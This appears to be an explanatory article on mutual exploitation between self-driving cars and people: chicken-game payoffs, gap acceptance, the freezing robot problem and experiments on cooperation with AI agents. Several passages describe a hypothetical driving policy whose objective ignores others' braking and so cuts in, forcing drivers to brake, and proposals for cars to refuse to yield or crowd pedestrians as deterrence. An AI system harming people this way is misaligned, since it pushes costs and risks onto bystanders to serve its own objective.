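# How People and Self-Driving Cars Exploit Each Other's Predictable Yielding

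## What does it mean for a driver and a self-driving car to exploit each other?

A self-driving car and a person will often want the same stretch of road at the same moment, and one of them has to yield by slowing, stopping or waiting so that the other can go first. Markkula, Madigan and colleagues (2020), in *Defining interactions*, call this a space-sharing conflict. People routinely settle such conflicts by predicting what the other will do. Problems can start when one side yields so predictably that the other begins to count on it. A driver who is sure that the car will brake can cut in ahead of it, and the car can do the same to a driver if its software confidently predicts that the driver will brake.

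### One merge and one crosswalk

*A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023) describes a recorded motorway merge between two human drivers. The car on the ramp is ahead of the car in the motorway lane but much slower. Both drivers adjust, the ramp driver by accelerating and the motorway driver by slowing down. Once it is clear who will go first, the motorway driver stops slowing and the ramp driver keeps accelerating, which helps to keep a safe gap between them.

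This time the car in the motorway lane is self-driving, and the ramp car is a little further back, so its driver would normally merge behind it. But the ramp driver recognises the sensors on the roof, remembers that cars like this one have always made room, and accelerates to pull in front. The self-driving car's software projects the ramp car's path into its own lane, computes that holding speed would lead to a crash and that braking would lose a few seconds, and brakes. The ramp driver gains a place, and the self-driving car's passengers and whoever is behind them lose some time.

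The roles can also be reversed, with the self-driving car on the ramp and a person driving on the motorway. The car's software compares two plans. Merging behind the motorway car would take a few seconds longer. Merging in front would avoid that delay without a crash as long as the motorway driver brakes, and the software predicts braking because people do brake when the alternative is a crash. So the self-driving car cuts in close ahead, and the driver brakes. Nobody crashed and the prediction was correct, so nothing in the outcome marks the plan as a mistake.

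The stakes for the person are higher in the crosswalk version. A self-driving car approaches at 50 km/h, and a pedestrian steps off the kerb when it is 15 metres away. The car's only acceptable response is to brake, and to stop in that distance it must brake at about 6.4 m/s², close to an emergency stop. The pedestrian would have let a human driver at that distance go by, for fear that the driver was not looking.

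A self-driving car can also exploit a person's predictable yielding. *A taxonomy of strategic human interactions in traffic conflicts* (Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki, 2021) describes a pedestrian with the right of way who has begun to cross just as a left-turning car starts its turn. Suppose the car is driven by software that predicts pedestrians will stop for moving cars. The pedestrian can walk on, hurry, slow down or wait. A prudent pedestrian waits, and the car goes first.

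### Who may go, and into how large a gap

Right of way is the rule about who goes first. According to the California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook*, a driver entering traffic must yield to vehicles already in the lanes, and pedestrians have the right of way in crosswalks, marked or not. But California's *Vehicle Code section 21950* forbids pedestrians to leave the kerb suddenly into the path of a car so close that it is an immediate hazard, or to delay traffic unnecessarily in a crosswalk. The pedestrian who stepped out at 15 metres was probably breaking the law, even in a crosswalk.

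A driver who has the right of way is not entitled to insist on it. The handbook tells drivers never to assume that others will yield to them, and to give up their own right of way when that will help prevent a collision. *Right of Way Rules*, an Indiana University of Pennsylvania teaching text for new drivers, says that the law does not let anyone take the right of way and only states who must yield. This advice is sound, but it makes exploitation possible because a careful driver will yield to someone who has no right to go.

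Gap acceptance is the decision to enter or cross the space between or in front of approaching vehicles. Engineers measure a gap in seconds, from the rear of one vehicle to the front of the next, and a person's critical gap is the smallest one they will accept. *Fast Long-Term Multi-Scenario Prediction for Maneuver Planning at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) gives typical figures of about 6 seconds to cross and 4 to merge for drivers coming from a side road. The National Academies' *Human Factors Guidelines for Road Systems* (2025) recommend that American road designers allow more time for a passenger car, 6.5 seconds to turn right or cross and 7.5 to turn left. The guidelines also define the critical gap statistically, as the one that average drivers accept half the time.

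Suppose traffic on the main road moves at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. One car passes the side road, and the next is 70 metres behind it, so the gap is 70 / 13.9, or about 5 seconds. A driver whose critical gap is 6.5 seconds (90 metres at this speed) waits, and a driver whose critical gap is 4 seconds (56 metres) pulls out.

Suppose the second driver goes. About three and a half seconds later, the entering car is moving at 5 m/s, and the approaching car is 25 metres behind, still at 13.9 m/s. Time to collision is the time until two road users would hit each other if both kept their current course and speed. The gap is closing at 8.9 m/s, so the time to collision is 25 / 8.9, or 2.8 seconds. Hayward introduced the measure in 1972, according to a National Academies text on traffic conflicts. Early Swedish researchers classed a conflict as serious if the time to collision was below 1.5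 seconds when someone began to brake or swerve. If the entering car stayed at 5 m/s, the approaching car would have to brake at about 1.6 m/s² to avoid contact. If the entering driver keeps accelerating, gentler braking will be enough.

Some of that braking is normal. In the National Academies guidelines, approaching vehicles are expected to slow for a turning car, with an average deceleration of 0.68 m/s². Drivers routinely take gaps that require others to brake this much.

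Nobody can observe a critical gap directly. If a driver turns down gaps of 3 and 4.5 seconds and then takes one of 6, the critical gap lies somewhere between 4.5 and 6. Troutbeck and Brilon's *Unsignalized Intersection Theory* explains how to estimate it from many such drivers. Let $r_i$ be the logarithm of the largest gap that driver $i$ rejected and $a_i$ the logarithm of the gap they accepted. The probability that their critical gap lies between the two is $F(a_i) - F(r_i)$, where $F$ is a cumulative normal distribution, and the analyst picks the mean and variance that maximize the product of these probabilities over all drivers. Standard traffic theory assumes that every driver has the same critical gap and applies it every time. Troutbeck and Brilon acknowledge that this is unrealistic but estimate that it changes predictions of road capacity by only a few per cent. The assumption is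 a much more serious problem when studying whether one person accepts different gaps in front of different cars.

Pedestrians choose gaps in traffic too. *Wait or cross?* (2026), a study of people crossing in front of automated truck platoons, lists many factors that affect this choice, including age, group size, luggage, waiting time and the weather.

### How software arrives at a decision

A driving policy is the rule, written by hand or learned, that maps what the car senses to what it does. Its objective is the quantity that its makers design or train it to maximise. *TerraZero* (2026) groups the planners on one public benchmark into those that use rules, imitation, a hybrid of rules and learning, or reinforcement learning.

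The simplest policies are hand-written. An engineer might program the car to enter a road only when the gap exceeds six seconds, which sets the car's critical gap.

A planner with a human model (a component that predicts what people will do) generates candidate manoeuvres, predicts how each nearby person would respond to each one, and scores the resulting futures against its objective. It starts the manoeuvre with the highest score, then repeats the whole process a moment later. The chosen manoeuvre is a best response, meaning the action that scores highest given the other party's predicted behaviour. Siebinga and colleagues point out that such planners model how people respond to the car but leave out how people influence the car in return. Many use a fixed human model, which assumes that people always respond to the same car behaviour in the same way. This assumption can fail once people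 learn.

Imitation learning adjusts a neural network until its output matches what human drivers did in recorded situations, so the network learns both their courtesy and their pushiness.

In reinforcement learning, the policy drives in a simulator, a reward function scores what happens, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. The result depends heavily on the other road users in the simulator. *DriveZero* (2026) uses some cars that replay recorded drives and others that follow a simple rule for keeping their distance. One variant adds self-play, in which copies of the policy drive up to ten of the other vehicles. Self-play need not involve any human behaviour, and *SPACeR* (2025) names divergence from human driving as one of the main obstacles to using it on real roads.

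A toy objective might look like this:

$$J = \text{progress} - a \cdot (\text{own braking}) - b \cdot (\text{collisions})$$

with $a$ and $b$ as weights. It looks reasonable, but other people's braking does not appear in it. A merge that forces the driver behind to brake hard scores exactly as well as one that disturbs nobody, provided that the driver does brake. The same kind of omission turns up in practice with simpler matters. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trace some of their policies' failures to a missing incentive to stop at stop signs.

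### What makes it exploitation

A driver or a self-driving car exploits the other when it predicts that the other will yield and therefore takes more than the rules or ordinary practice allow, leaving the other worse off.

A driver and a self-driving car can exploit each other without malice. Markkula and colleagues note that there is no clear-cut, objective way to determine whether a road user holds a given intention. A definition that depended on intention would therefore be hard to apply to a stranger in another car, let alone to a neural network. Here, "because" means only that the same party would not have gone if yielding had been in doubt, and an experimenter can test this by varying how likely the other is to yield.

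"Ordinary practice" is the weak point, because observers will sometimes disagree about what is customary. *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023) describes a laboratory merge in which the experimenters told both drivers that neither had the right of way. There was no priority rule to break, so only custom could determine whether a driver took too much.

Someone who has seen a self-driving car brake fifty times out of fifty should expect it to brake again. A pedestrian who used to wait for eye contact, and now steps onto the crosswalk in good time without it, has updated a belief correctly without exploiting the car, because the car slows as gently as it would have anyway. Exploitation starts from the same belief, so a questionnaire about trust can't distinguish the two. Evidence that people accept smaller gaps isn't enough either, because the car may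 hold its speed so steadily that they judge its arrival better and still clear the road with room to spare. Researchers can distinguish the two by measuring how hard the car has to brake, how long it has to wait and how low the time to collision falls, then comparing these with what the same people demand of human drivers.

For that comparison to be fair, waiting time, traffic and familiarity with the route have to be equal for both kinds of car. Drivers accept smaller gaps after a long wait, according to the National Academies guidelines, and there is some evidence that they also do so in heavy traffic and on familiar routes. What the experimenters tell people about the car may also affect the results. *In the driver's mind* (2024), a study of overtaking, raises this possibility and recommends mixing self-driving and human-driven cars at random from trial to trial, so that participants do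 not spend a whole block of trials knowing which kind they will meet.

**Ordinary signalling.** A driver who edges towards the next lane with the indicator on is asking for room, and the driver behind can still refuse. Markkula and colleagues call the edging implicit communication, which is movement that both changes the car's position and signals something to others. Sarkar and colleagues define a violation as any case in which a road user proceeds without the right of way. They call it responsive if the road user adjusts when the other party reclaims its right, and unresponsive if the road user carries on regardless. A simulator test could distinguish asking from taking by having the other car hold its speed. A driver who was asking would drop back early, while one who was counting on the other car to brake would drop back late or not at all. If neither yields, they crash, which is the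 worst outcome in the game of chicken, where each prefers to go first.

**Using a right of way one really has** is not exploitation, even when it relies on a prediction that the other party will yield. A pedestrian who keeps walking at a steady pace while a car tries to turn across the crosswalk may not have noticed the car, or may expect the driver to give way on seeing that the pedestrian will not. Sarkar and colleagues allow for both explanations. In either case, the pedestrian takes only what the rules already grant. The same is true of a self-driving car that keeps its lane and speed while someone tries to squeeze in from a ramp. A video that shows the signals, the markings and who arrived first will usually be enough to tell who had the right of way. Judging is harder when someone stretches that right, for example by dawdling in a crosswalk to hold up a car that will wait indefinitely.

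All of these tests also apply to a driving policy, and they are easier to run on a policy than on a person. An engineer can put the policy through the same merge many times and change only whether the human model forecasts that the driver will brake or hold speed. The policy is exploiting the driver if the car goes in front only when the forecast is braking, and if doing so takes a place that belonged to the driver and makes that driver brake harder than is customary. Researchers can't repeat a merge this exactly with a person, so the evidence for people has to come from many encounters that differ only in the kind of car or in its record of yielding.

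## Why does a car that always yields invite people to go first?

Whether going first is worthwhile depends on how likely the other party is to yield, and the game of chicken shows how likely that must be. The game is named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face, but if neither swerves, they crash. Suppose a person and a self-driving car are heading for the same space, and each must choose whether to yield, the equivalent of swerving, or go, without knowing what the other will do. The first number in each cell is the person's payoff and the second is the car's, which represents its passengers' time and safety.

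| | Car yields | Car goes |
|---|---|---|
| Person yields | 70, 70 | 20, 100 |
| Person goes | 100, 20 | 0, 0 |

In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) used these payoffs in a laboratory game where each point was worth two cents. In traffic terms, two parties who both yield lose a moment working out who goes first. If only one yields, the other loses no time.

Let $p$ be the probability that the car yields. Going earns the person 100 if the car yields and nothing if it doesn't, so $100p$ on average. Waiting earns $70p + 20(1-p)$. Going is the better choice when

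$$100p > 70p + 20(1-p), \quad \text{that is, when } p > 0.4.$$

If a car yields half the time, a person averages 50 points by going and 45 by waiting, so going is only slightly better. If the car always yields, going earns 100 points and waiting earns 70. A person who switches from waiting to going then gains 30 points, but the car drops from 70 to 20, so their combined total is 20 points lower than if both had yielded.

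The argument also works with the roles swapped. Suppose the car's software forecasts a 95 per cent chance that a driver will brake. Going then earns the car 95 on average, and yielding earns it 67.5. The driver's fall from 70 to 20 doesn't affect the car's choice if its objective leaves out other people's braking, as the toy objective in the previous section did. Once the car has visibly started to cut in, braking is the driver's best response, because it earns 20 and going earns 0, so the forecast comes true.

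*A game theoretic framework for incentive-based models of intrinsic motivation* calls the player who drives straight the "exploiter". That label is too broad for traffic because the payoffs don't reflect who had the right of way.

The break-even point of 0.4 is also much too low for a real street, since a crash in this table is only 20 points worse than giving way to someone who goes. If each player lost 1,000 points in a crash, a person would need to be about 97 per cent sure that the other would yield before choosing to go. People need to be more certain when a crash would be worse, and a car that always stops lets them be certain.

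### Crosswalk chicken

Adam Millard-Ball, then an environmental studies professor at UC Santa Cruz, applied this reasoning to pedestrians in a 2016 journal article, *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) says that pedestrians on most streets yield to cars even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose from a collision. According to the article, as quoted in UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*, someone about to cross weighs the time saved, compared with waiting for a gap or taking a detour, against the chance of injury or death. Drivers don't usually want to run anyone over, but any given driver may be drunk or looking at a phone.

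A pedestrian's choice to step out is sensitive to even a small chance that the car won't stop. Suppose, using invented numbers, that crossing now saves 20 seconds and that the pedestrian considers being hit as bad as losing a million seconds. Stepping out is then worthwhile only if the chance that the car fails to stop is below 20 in a million, or 1 in 50,000. If human drivers fail to stop once in 10,000 times, the expected loss is 100 seconds and the pedestrian waits. If a self-driving car fails once in a million times, the expected loss is one second and the pedestrian goes. The risk from a few bad drivers therefore makes pedestrians wait for careful drivers too, while a self-driving fleet without that risk gives them little reason to wait.

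Millard-Ball limits this claim to cases where the car has enough room to brake. At 50 km/h, the car in the earlier crosswalk example needed to brake at 6.4 m/s² to stop within 15 metres. To stop within 10 metres, it would need to brake at about 9.6 m/s², even with no reaction delay. That is around the limit for good tyres on a dry road, so stepping out at the last moment is still dangerous even if the software works well.

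One of three futures Millard-Ball describes for cities is "pedestrian supremacy", in which people in dense centres cross wherever they like. Car journeys there become so slow that many people walk or cycle instead, and cars drop their passengers at the edge of the commercial district. In a passage UC Santa Cruz quotes from the article, he compares the ride for anyone who stays in the car to driving along a road full of unsupervised five-year-olds.

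A city could instead protect traffic speeds by removing crosswalks, fencing off the pavement and fining jaywalkers. Pedestrians who broke the rules would then be mainly liable for collisions, according to Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles*. In *Driverless cars on collision course*, Arnold (2018) compares the fences to the jaywalking laws of a century ago and would rather give the space to walking and cycling.

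The remaining possibility is that people keep driving themselves. A driver can't read email on the way, but pedestrians are still wary of human drivers, and the time this saves may be worth more. That would give the makers of self-driving cars a commercial reason to build cars that yield less.

Millard-Ball calls the exercise a thought experiment, and it is best read as an account of incentives rather than a forecast. He also applies it to encounters between self-driving cars, which could worsen congestion by cutting in and relying on each other to brake.

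Much of the bolder crossing Millard-Ball predicts would not be exploitation, because people would be using a right of way they already have. A pedestrian who has priority at a crosswalk and waits anyway gets 20 points while the driver gets 100, although by law the payoffs should be reversed. Cars that make it safe to cross will be slower, but the old speed depended on people being afraid to use their rights. The Register (2016) quotes Millard-Ball describing slower cars as a trade-off for a street that is more attractive to pedestrians. TransportXtra's *Self driving cars will pave way for people friendly streets* reports further gains he expects, such as cyclists riding in the traffic lane and parents letting children play on residential streets. Whether bolder crossing is a problem therefore depends partly on where people do it, since someone who steps out suddenly in the middle of a block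 is taking priority that belongs to the car.

### Chicken in steps

A pedestrian and a car approach each other over several seconds, and either can change speed along the way. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and Markkula, 2018) models this as a game called sequential chicken. Each player moves along a line of squares towards the point where their paths cross. On every turn, both choose at the same moment whether to move two squares or one, and moving one counts as yielding. Each turn adds a penalty for lost time, and if both arrive together they crash and receive a much larger penalty. The players can't steer or stop completely, and they can signal to each other only through their speed.

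Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, describe how to solve it. Let $v_{y,x}$ be the pair of payoffs the players can expect when the car is $y$ squares from the crossing point and the pedestrian is $x$ squares away. Each turn is a small game of chicken whose four outcomes are the positions it can lead to:

$$v_{y,x} = \text{value}\begin{bmatrix} v_{y-1,\,x-1} & v_{y-1,\,x-2} \\ v_{y-2,\,x-1} & v_{y-2,\,x-2} \end{bmatrix}$$

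The rows are the car's choices (slow, then fast) and the columns are the pedestrian's. "Value" means the payoff each player can expect at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. The payoffs for crashing and for getting across are known, so a computer can calculate the values for the positions nearest the crossing point first and work outwards.

When the two players are equally far from the crossing point, the model's solution has each of them choose at random, with set probabilities, whether to slow down, because an opponent could foresee and exploit a fixed plan (Camara, Romano and colleagues, 2018, *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles*). At a distance, both players nearly always keep going. The chance that a player slows on any given turn then rises towards one half as they get closer. If one slows and the other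 doesn't, the tie is broken, and both then go at full speed, with the one that didn't slow crossing first. But the cumulative probability that a player has yielded approaches 1 without ever reaching it, so there is always some chance that neither slows in time (Soni and Fox, 2026, *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*).

Now suppose that the car slows on every turn in a conflict. The pedestrian's best response is to go fast on every turn, which saves time and carries no risk. The next pedestrian does the same. If someone arrives every five seconds and each person holds the car up for five seconds, the car never moves. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. Camara and Fox conclude that the car must sometimes refuse to yield, and that in a still smaller share of encounters it will hit someone. In the crosswalk example, the pedestrian would go back to waiting if the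 car failed to stop slightly more often than once in 50,000 times.

The car stops completely only if people keep crossing without a gap. On a street where one pedestrian steps out each minute, the same car loses five seconds a minute, which its passengers might hardly notice. The model is most relevant where nobody has clear legal priority, such as an unmarked junction or a pavement that people share with delivery robots. At a marked crosswalk, a car that sometimes refused to yield would be breaking the law.

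How often the car has to refuse to yield depends on how much people mind being hit, which the researchers estimate from behaviour and express in seconds of lost time. Camara and colleagues began with a board game in which eight pairs of players moved towards a junction. The players behaved as if saving time mattered more than avoiding a collision, and they collided more often when the experimenters offered chocolates for winning. In a later experiment described by Camara and Fox, pairs of people walked towards each other, and their behaviour implied that a collision was about as bad as losing 3 seconds. In virtual reality, with a simulated car, people would give up almost any amount of time to avoid a crash. These large differences reflect the experimental settings more than how people value their lives.

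Soni and Fox ran the first test with a real vehicle, a small single-passenger one. Twenty-seven people each crossed in front of it 20 times. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and participants had to take small steps, one foot to a tile, to slow them down by a similar ratio. The vehicle set its speed using sequential chicken, and an experimenter on board could cut the power at any time. Pedestrians won 57 per cent of the contested situations. Their chance of yielding rose as they got closer, much as in the model, and the best fit again treated a crash as equivalent to losing 3 seconds.

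The experimenter had to make three emergency stops. The participants involved later said they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without that safeguard. Three incidents are weak evidence, but these participants were more aggressive because they were sure someone would stop the car.

The close fit is modest support for the model. Its solution assumes both players assign the same penalty to a crash, yet the vehicle's controller used 100 seconds and the fitted value for people was 3. In the last metre, people nearly always yielded, but the model predicts they would yield about half the time. Soni and Fox acknowledge both problems and say another model might fit the data better. Their controller also has no memory, so it treats a pedestrian's twentieth crossing like the first. Sequential chicken shows why constant yielding is a losing strategy, but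 it doesn't describe how people find out that a car always yields.

### A smaller penalty than a crash

Camara and Fox call letting cars hit people an unethical solution. They warn that a resulting death might legally count as premeditated, because someone programmed the car to allow it.

Camara and Fox propose making the penalty smaller and more frequent. In this model, the deterrent effect on the pedestrian depends on the size of the penalty multiplied by its probability. A 1 in 50,000 chance of losing a million seconds is just enough to cancel out a saving of 20 seconds, and so is a 1 in 2 chance of something as unpleasant as losing 40 seconds. They suggest that the car could impose the smaller penalty by coming uncomfortably close, since people dislike it when others enter their personal space. The anthropologist Edward Hall divided the space around a person into zones in the 1960s: intimate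 up to 0.45 metres, personal up to 1.2, social up to 3.6 and public beyond that.

Camara and Fox also work out at what distances a pedestrian depends on the car. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s needs about 1.4 seconds to cross the width of a 2-metre-wide car, and a car approaching at 5 m/s covers 7.1 metres in that time. Beyond 7.1 metres, the pedestrian can get clear even if the car doesn't slow down. If the car takes half a second to react and brakes at 7 m/s², it needs 4.3 metres to stop, so a crash is unavoidable at any shorter distance. Between 4.3 and 7.1 metres, only the car can prevent the crash. Camara and Fox call this the trust zone, and for a car moving at walking pace its outer edge comes within 4 per cent of Hall's social zone. A car could keep rolling into the trust zone, make the pedestrian uneasy and still stop in time.

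Having the car come too close to pedestrians is a much better idea than a deliberate crash, but a penalty smaller than the time saved by going first won't deter anyone, even if the car imposes it every time. One reading of the low value in Soni and Fox's experiment is that pedestrians find a car coming too close as bad as losing 3 seconds. If so, the threat won't stop someone who would otherwise wait 20 seconds, though it could still persuade someone to yield when the delay is only a second or two.

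The discomfort may also wear off as people learn that the car always stops, since an approaching car is frightening partly because it might not. Soni and Fox pool all 20 crossings in their fit, so it can't show whether this happened. The penalty would also fall on innocent people, including those who are crossing lawfully or haven't seen the car. Camara and Fox say it is unclear whether deliberately imposing even small harms on the public is legal. They mention horns and water jets as other possible penalties, which raise the same problem.

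### When people can't tell the cars apart

Suppose instead that pedestrians can't tell self-driving cars from human-driven ones, and that human drivers fail to stop once in 10,000 times while self-driving cars always stop. The risk of stepping out is then 1 in 10,000 multiplied by the share of cars with human drivers. Stepping out becomes worthwhile for someone who would save a minute when that share falls below three-fifths, and for someone who would save 20 seconds only when it falls below a fifth. As self-driving cars became more common, stepping out would therefore spread gradually, starting with the people in the greatest hurry.

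Millard-Ball allows that people who can't tell the cars apart may wait until they are sure a car has seen them, according to The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell*. IBTimes UK's *Autonomous Volvos will look like normal cars to prevent bullying* reports that Volvo planned in 2016 to use the same uncertainty by leaving its self-driving test cars unmarked. Its engineer Erik Coelingh was "pretty sure" that other drivers would brake hard in front of marked cars or get in their way. Leaving a car unmarked stops protecting it once people recognise the sensors on its roof, however many other cars have human drivers.

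Pedestrians who get used to stepping out in front of self-driving cars may do the same to a human driver who isn't looking. An article in ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International describes simulations in which the inconsistency between how self-driving and human-driven cars behave could lead to more crashes during the transition to self-driving cars.

### Fines and angry looks

Going scores 30 points more than waiting when the car is certain to yield, so the law can restore the deterrent with an expected fine worth more than 30 points. The expected fine is the amount of the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, so a rule that police rarely enforce would need a very large fine. Cameras can raise the chance of having to pay. Camara and Fox cite reports that Shenzhen, in China, has tried using face recognition to fine jaywalkers.

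Fines do little to deter drivers who take small advantages. A police officer may not bother with a driver who pulls out and makes a self-driving car slow gently, since drivers routinely expect approaching traffic to brake a little. Fines also don't deter pedestrians from stepping out where they have the right of way, because the law is on their side.

Karpus and colleagues suggest that guilt, or an angry look from another driver, may be enough to keep people considerate in traffic. If the guilt or the look outweighs the 30 points gained by cutting in, a driver won't cut in even when the other is sure to brake. A self-driving car can't give anyone an angry look, although its passengers can. Experiments can test whether people are more willing to exploit a machine than another person.

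Scientific American points out that crossing is riskier where pedestrians normally wait, which gives them more reason to wait. A car that stops regardless of local habit takes away that reason. In UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change*, Millard-Ball says that self-driving cars could change norms because of how safe people feel around them. But he doesn't expect everyone to take advantage, and told The Register that some people will let the cars through. The mix may well differ from place to place. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* reports that the tendency to exploit cooperative machines, found in earlier laboratory games, does not hold in every culture.

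## Are people readier to exploit a machine than another person?

In a game of chicken, going first earns a player as much on average against a machine as against another person if both are equally likely to yield. If people still go first more often against the machine, something other than money must be restraining them with each other. Karpus and colleagues tested whether people treat machines differently in this way in nine online experiments with 1,975 people in the United States.

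Each person played one game once, for a bonus of up to two dollars. The experimenters told them whether the other player was a person or an AI agent. Most of the instructions described the agent as developed to care about outcomes much as people do. The experimenters recorded how often people cooperated with each other in each game, then simply programmed the agent to cooperate at the same rate, so the chance of meeting a cooperative partner was the same in both groups.

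### Mistrust or exploitation

People might cooperate less with a machine because they mistrust it, expecting it to act selfishly and wanting to protect themselves. Or they might exploit the machine because they expect it to cooperate. To tell these motives apart, the experimenters recorded what participants chose and asked what they expected the other player to do.

| Game and role | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with AI | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected AI to cooperate |
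|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

None of the differences in expectation was statistically significant.

In the Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and 100 for themselves with nothing for the first player. Mistrust can't explain the drop in second players' cooperation from 75 to 34 per cent, because they choose after learning that the first player has cooperated.

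In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players choose at once. Each gets 70 points if both cooperate and 30 if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 100 and the cooperator gets nothing. A player who expects the other to defect should also defect, so mistrust could explain some of the gap between cooperation with people and with AI. But the gap remains among participants who expected cooperation, of whom 71 per cent cooperated with a person and 54 per cent with AI.

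In Chicken, the closest of these games to traffic, participants yielded less often to AI than to other people. Unlike in the other games, mistrust would have made them yield more often, because someone who fears that the other player will go should yield. Even so, many people were considerate to the AI agent. It yielded 69 per cent of the time, so going would have earned a participant 69 points on average and yielding 54.5, a difference of 29 cents. Among those who expected it to yield, 57 per cent yielded anyway, compared with 73 per cent of those who expected a person to yield.

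The evidence is much stronger for the Trust game than for Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Karpus and colleagues tested only whether people cooperated less with AI. This is reasonable because they had predicted that direction, but in a test for a difference in either direction, the results for Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma would have just missed the usual 5 per cent threshold. They also repeated Trust and Chicken with different descriptions of the agent, one of which said that its earnings would go to the institution it represented. The 422 people who played Trust were still keen to exploit the agent. The 214 who played Chicken cooperated more than the earlier participants. Karpus and colleagues attribute this partly to weaker exploitation and partly to greater caution and willingness to cooperate in general, perhaps because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

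### Rivalry and guilt

People might also defect against a machine just to beat it. In the Stag Hunt, two cooperators get 100 points each, a defector gets 50 whatever the other player does, and someone who cooperates alone gets nothing. Defecting against a cooperator therefore halves a player's earnings but puts that player ahead. If participants had mainly wanted to beat the machine, they would have defected much more often against AI than against people. The difference between 86 and 80 per cent was not significant, so rivalry is unlikely to be the main explanation. However, a small effect could easily go undetected in groups of about 100.

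Earlier research that Karpus and colleagues cite found that people cooperate less with members of other groups because they expect less cooperation from them. Their own results don't fit this pattern either, because participants expected about as much cooperation from AI as from people.

The last experiment used a new game called Reciprocity. The first player passes the decision to the second, who can take a safe payoff or pass the decision back. Passing it back is risky and can't earn the second player anything extra. If the decision comes back, the first player chooses between a dollar each and taking two dollars for themselves. In this position, 43 per cent of first players shared the money when the second player was a person, but only 22 per cent did when it was AI. Those who took everything felt less guilty if the other player was AI.

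This fits the suggestion that guilt restrains drivers who could safely cut in. But participants reported their feelings after seeing the outcome, so their answers can't establish that weaker guilt caused the exploitation. Karpus and colleagues also suggest that people may think a cooperative person has given something up, while a cooperative machine has done what it was built to do. A driver who thinks this way would not feel obliged to return the favour when a self-driving car brakes.

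### When people expect a machine to be selfish

Mistrust does appear in other experiments. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT made choices on behalf of real people, who kept the resulting money. In most versions, participants made two choices in each game, one for if the other person decided and one for if ChatGPT did. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma was 56 per cent with a person and 49 per cent with ChatGPT. In the Stag Hunt it was 76 and 70 per cent.

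The Stag Hunt result points to mistrust, because in that game nobody can earn more by defecting against a player they expect to cooperate. Participants also rated AI as less trustworthy and less cooperative than people. They were wrong about these two games, where ChatGPT always cooperated, but they couldn't find out because they got no feedback between games.

Mistrust isn't the whole explanation, though. In the Trust game, participants who had already received the other side's trust returned an average of 2.55 units out of 6 to a person and 2.35 when ChatGPT had made the decision. They also said they cared less about equality when AI was deciding. Dvorak and colleagues say they can't identify the mechanism, though they consider a general lack of trust the most natural explanation. Participants may also have exaggerated the difference because they were asked for both choices side by side.

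People who expect a self-driving car to be selfish will wait for it. The kind of mistrust that lowered cooperation with ChatGPT would therefore discourage people from cutting in or stepping out in front of the car. This effect would disappear as they repeatedly saw the car brake, but any lack of guilt about exploiting its caution could remain.

Participants who didn't know whether ChatGPT or a person was deciding behaved as they did towards people. That gives some support to Volvo's plan to leave its test cars unmarked.

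### Equal cooperation can hide different motives

In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) ran a Prisoner's Dilemma with 402 people in the United Kingdom. They labelled each partner as a human or an AI bot and added a gender label (male, female, non-binary or none). Participants cooperated with human partners 50.7 per cent of the time and with AI partners 47.8 per cent of the time, but the difference was not significant.

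But the reasons for defecting differed. When participants defected against a human, they had expected that partner to cooperate in 29.9 per cent of cases, compared with 41.1 per cent against AI. As a share of all choices, exploitation (defecting while expecting the other player to cooperate) rose from about 15 per cent with humans to 21 per cent with AI, while defection by people who expected the other player to defect fell from about 35 to 31 per cent. Because the two changes partly cancelled out, an experiment that recorded only how often people cooperated would have missed most of this difference.

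Gender labels affected cooperation more than whether the partner was a human or a bot. Participants cooperated with 62 per cent of female-labelled humans and 39 per cent of male-labelled ones, compared with 55 per cent of female-labelled bots and 40 per cent of male-labelled ones. Bazazi and colleagues suggest that the labels may have made the bots seem more human and so narrowed the overall gap, but they had no unlabelled bots for comparison. Participants cooperated most with female-labelled partners, but when they defected against them, they were more likely to be exploiting them than when they defected against any other group. A human name or voice may therefore not protect a self-driving car from exploitation.

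### Japan and the United States

*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, a later paper led by Karpus, tested 600 people in Japan on the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma and compared their choices with the earlier American data. Among second players in the Trust game, 66 per cent of the participants in Japan cooperated with a person and 56 per cent with AI. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the rates were 41 per cent with a person and 42 per cent with AI. Neither difference was significant.

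People in Japan may still exploit machines more than they exploit other people. The researchers calculate that they had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting a gap as large as the one they observed across the two games. The evidence that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States is stronger, but it comes mainly from the Trust game.

Feelings of guilt differed between the two countries too. On a scale from 0 to 6, Americans who had exploited a cooperative partner rated their guilt at 1.5 on average if the partner was a person and 0.7 if it was AI. Japanese participants who had exploited AI rated theirs at 2.5, and felt about as guilty when they had exploited a person. The researchers caution that this is only a correlation and that the two countries differ in many ways besides culture. They also cite a study in which people in China considered it more acceptable to mistreat automated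 vehicles in traffic than human-driven ones, so the Japanese result may not extend to neighbouring countries.

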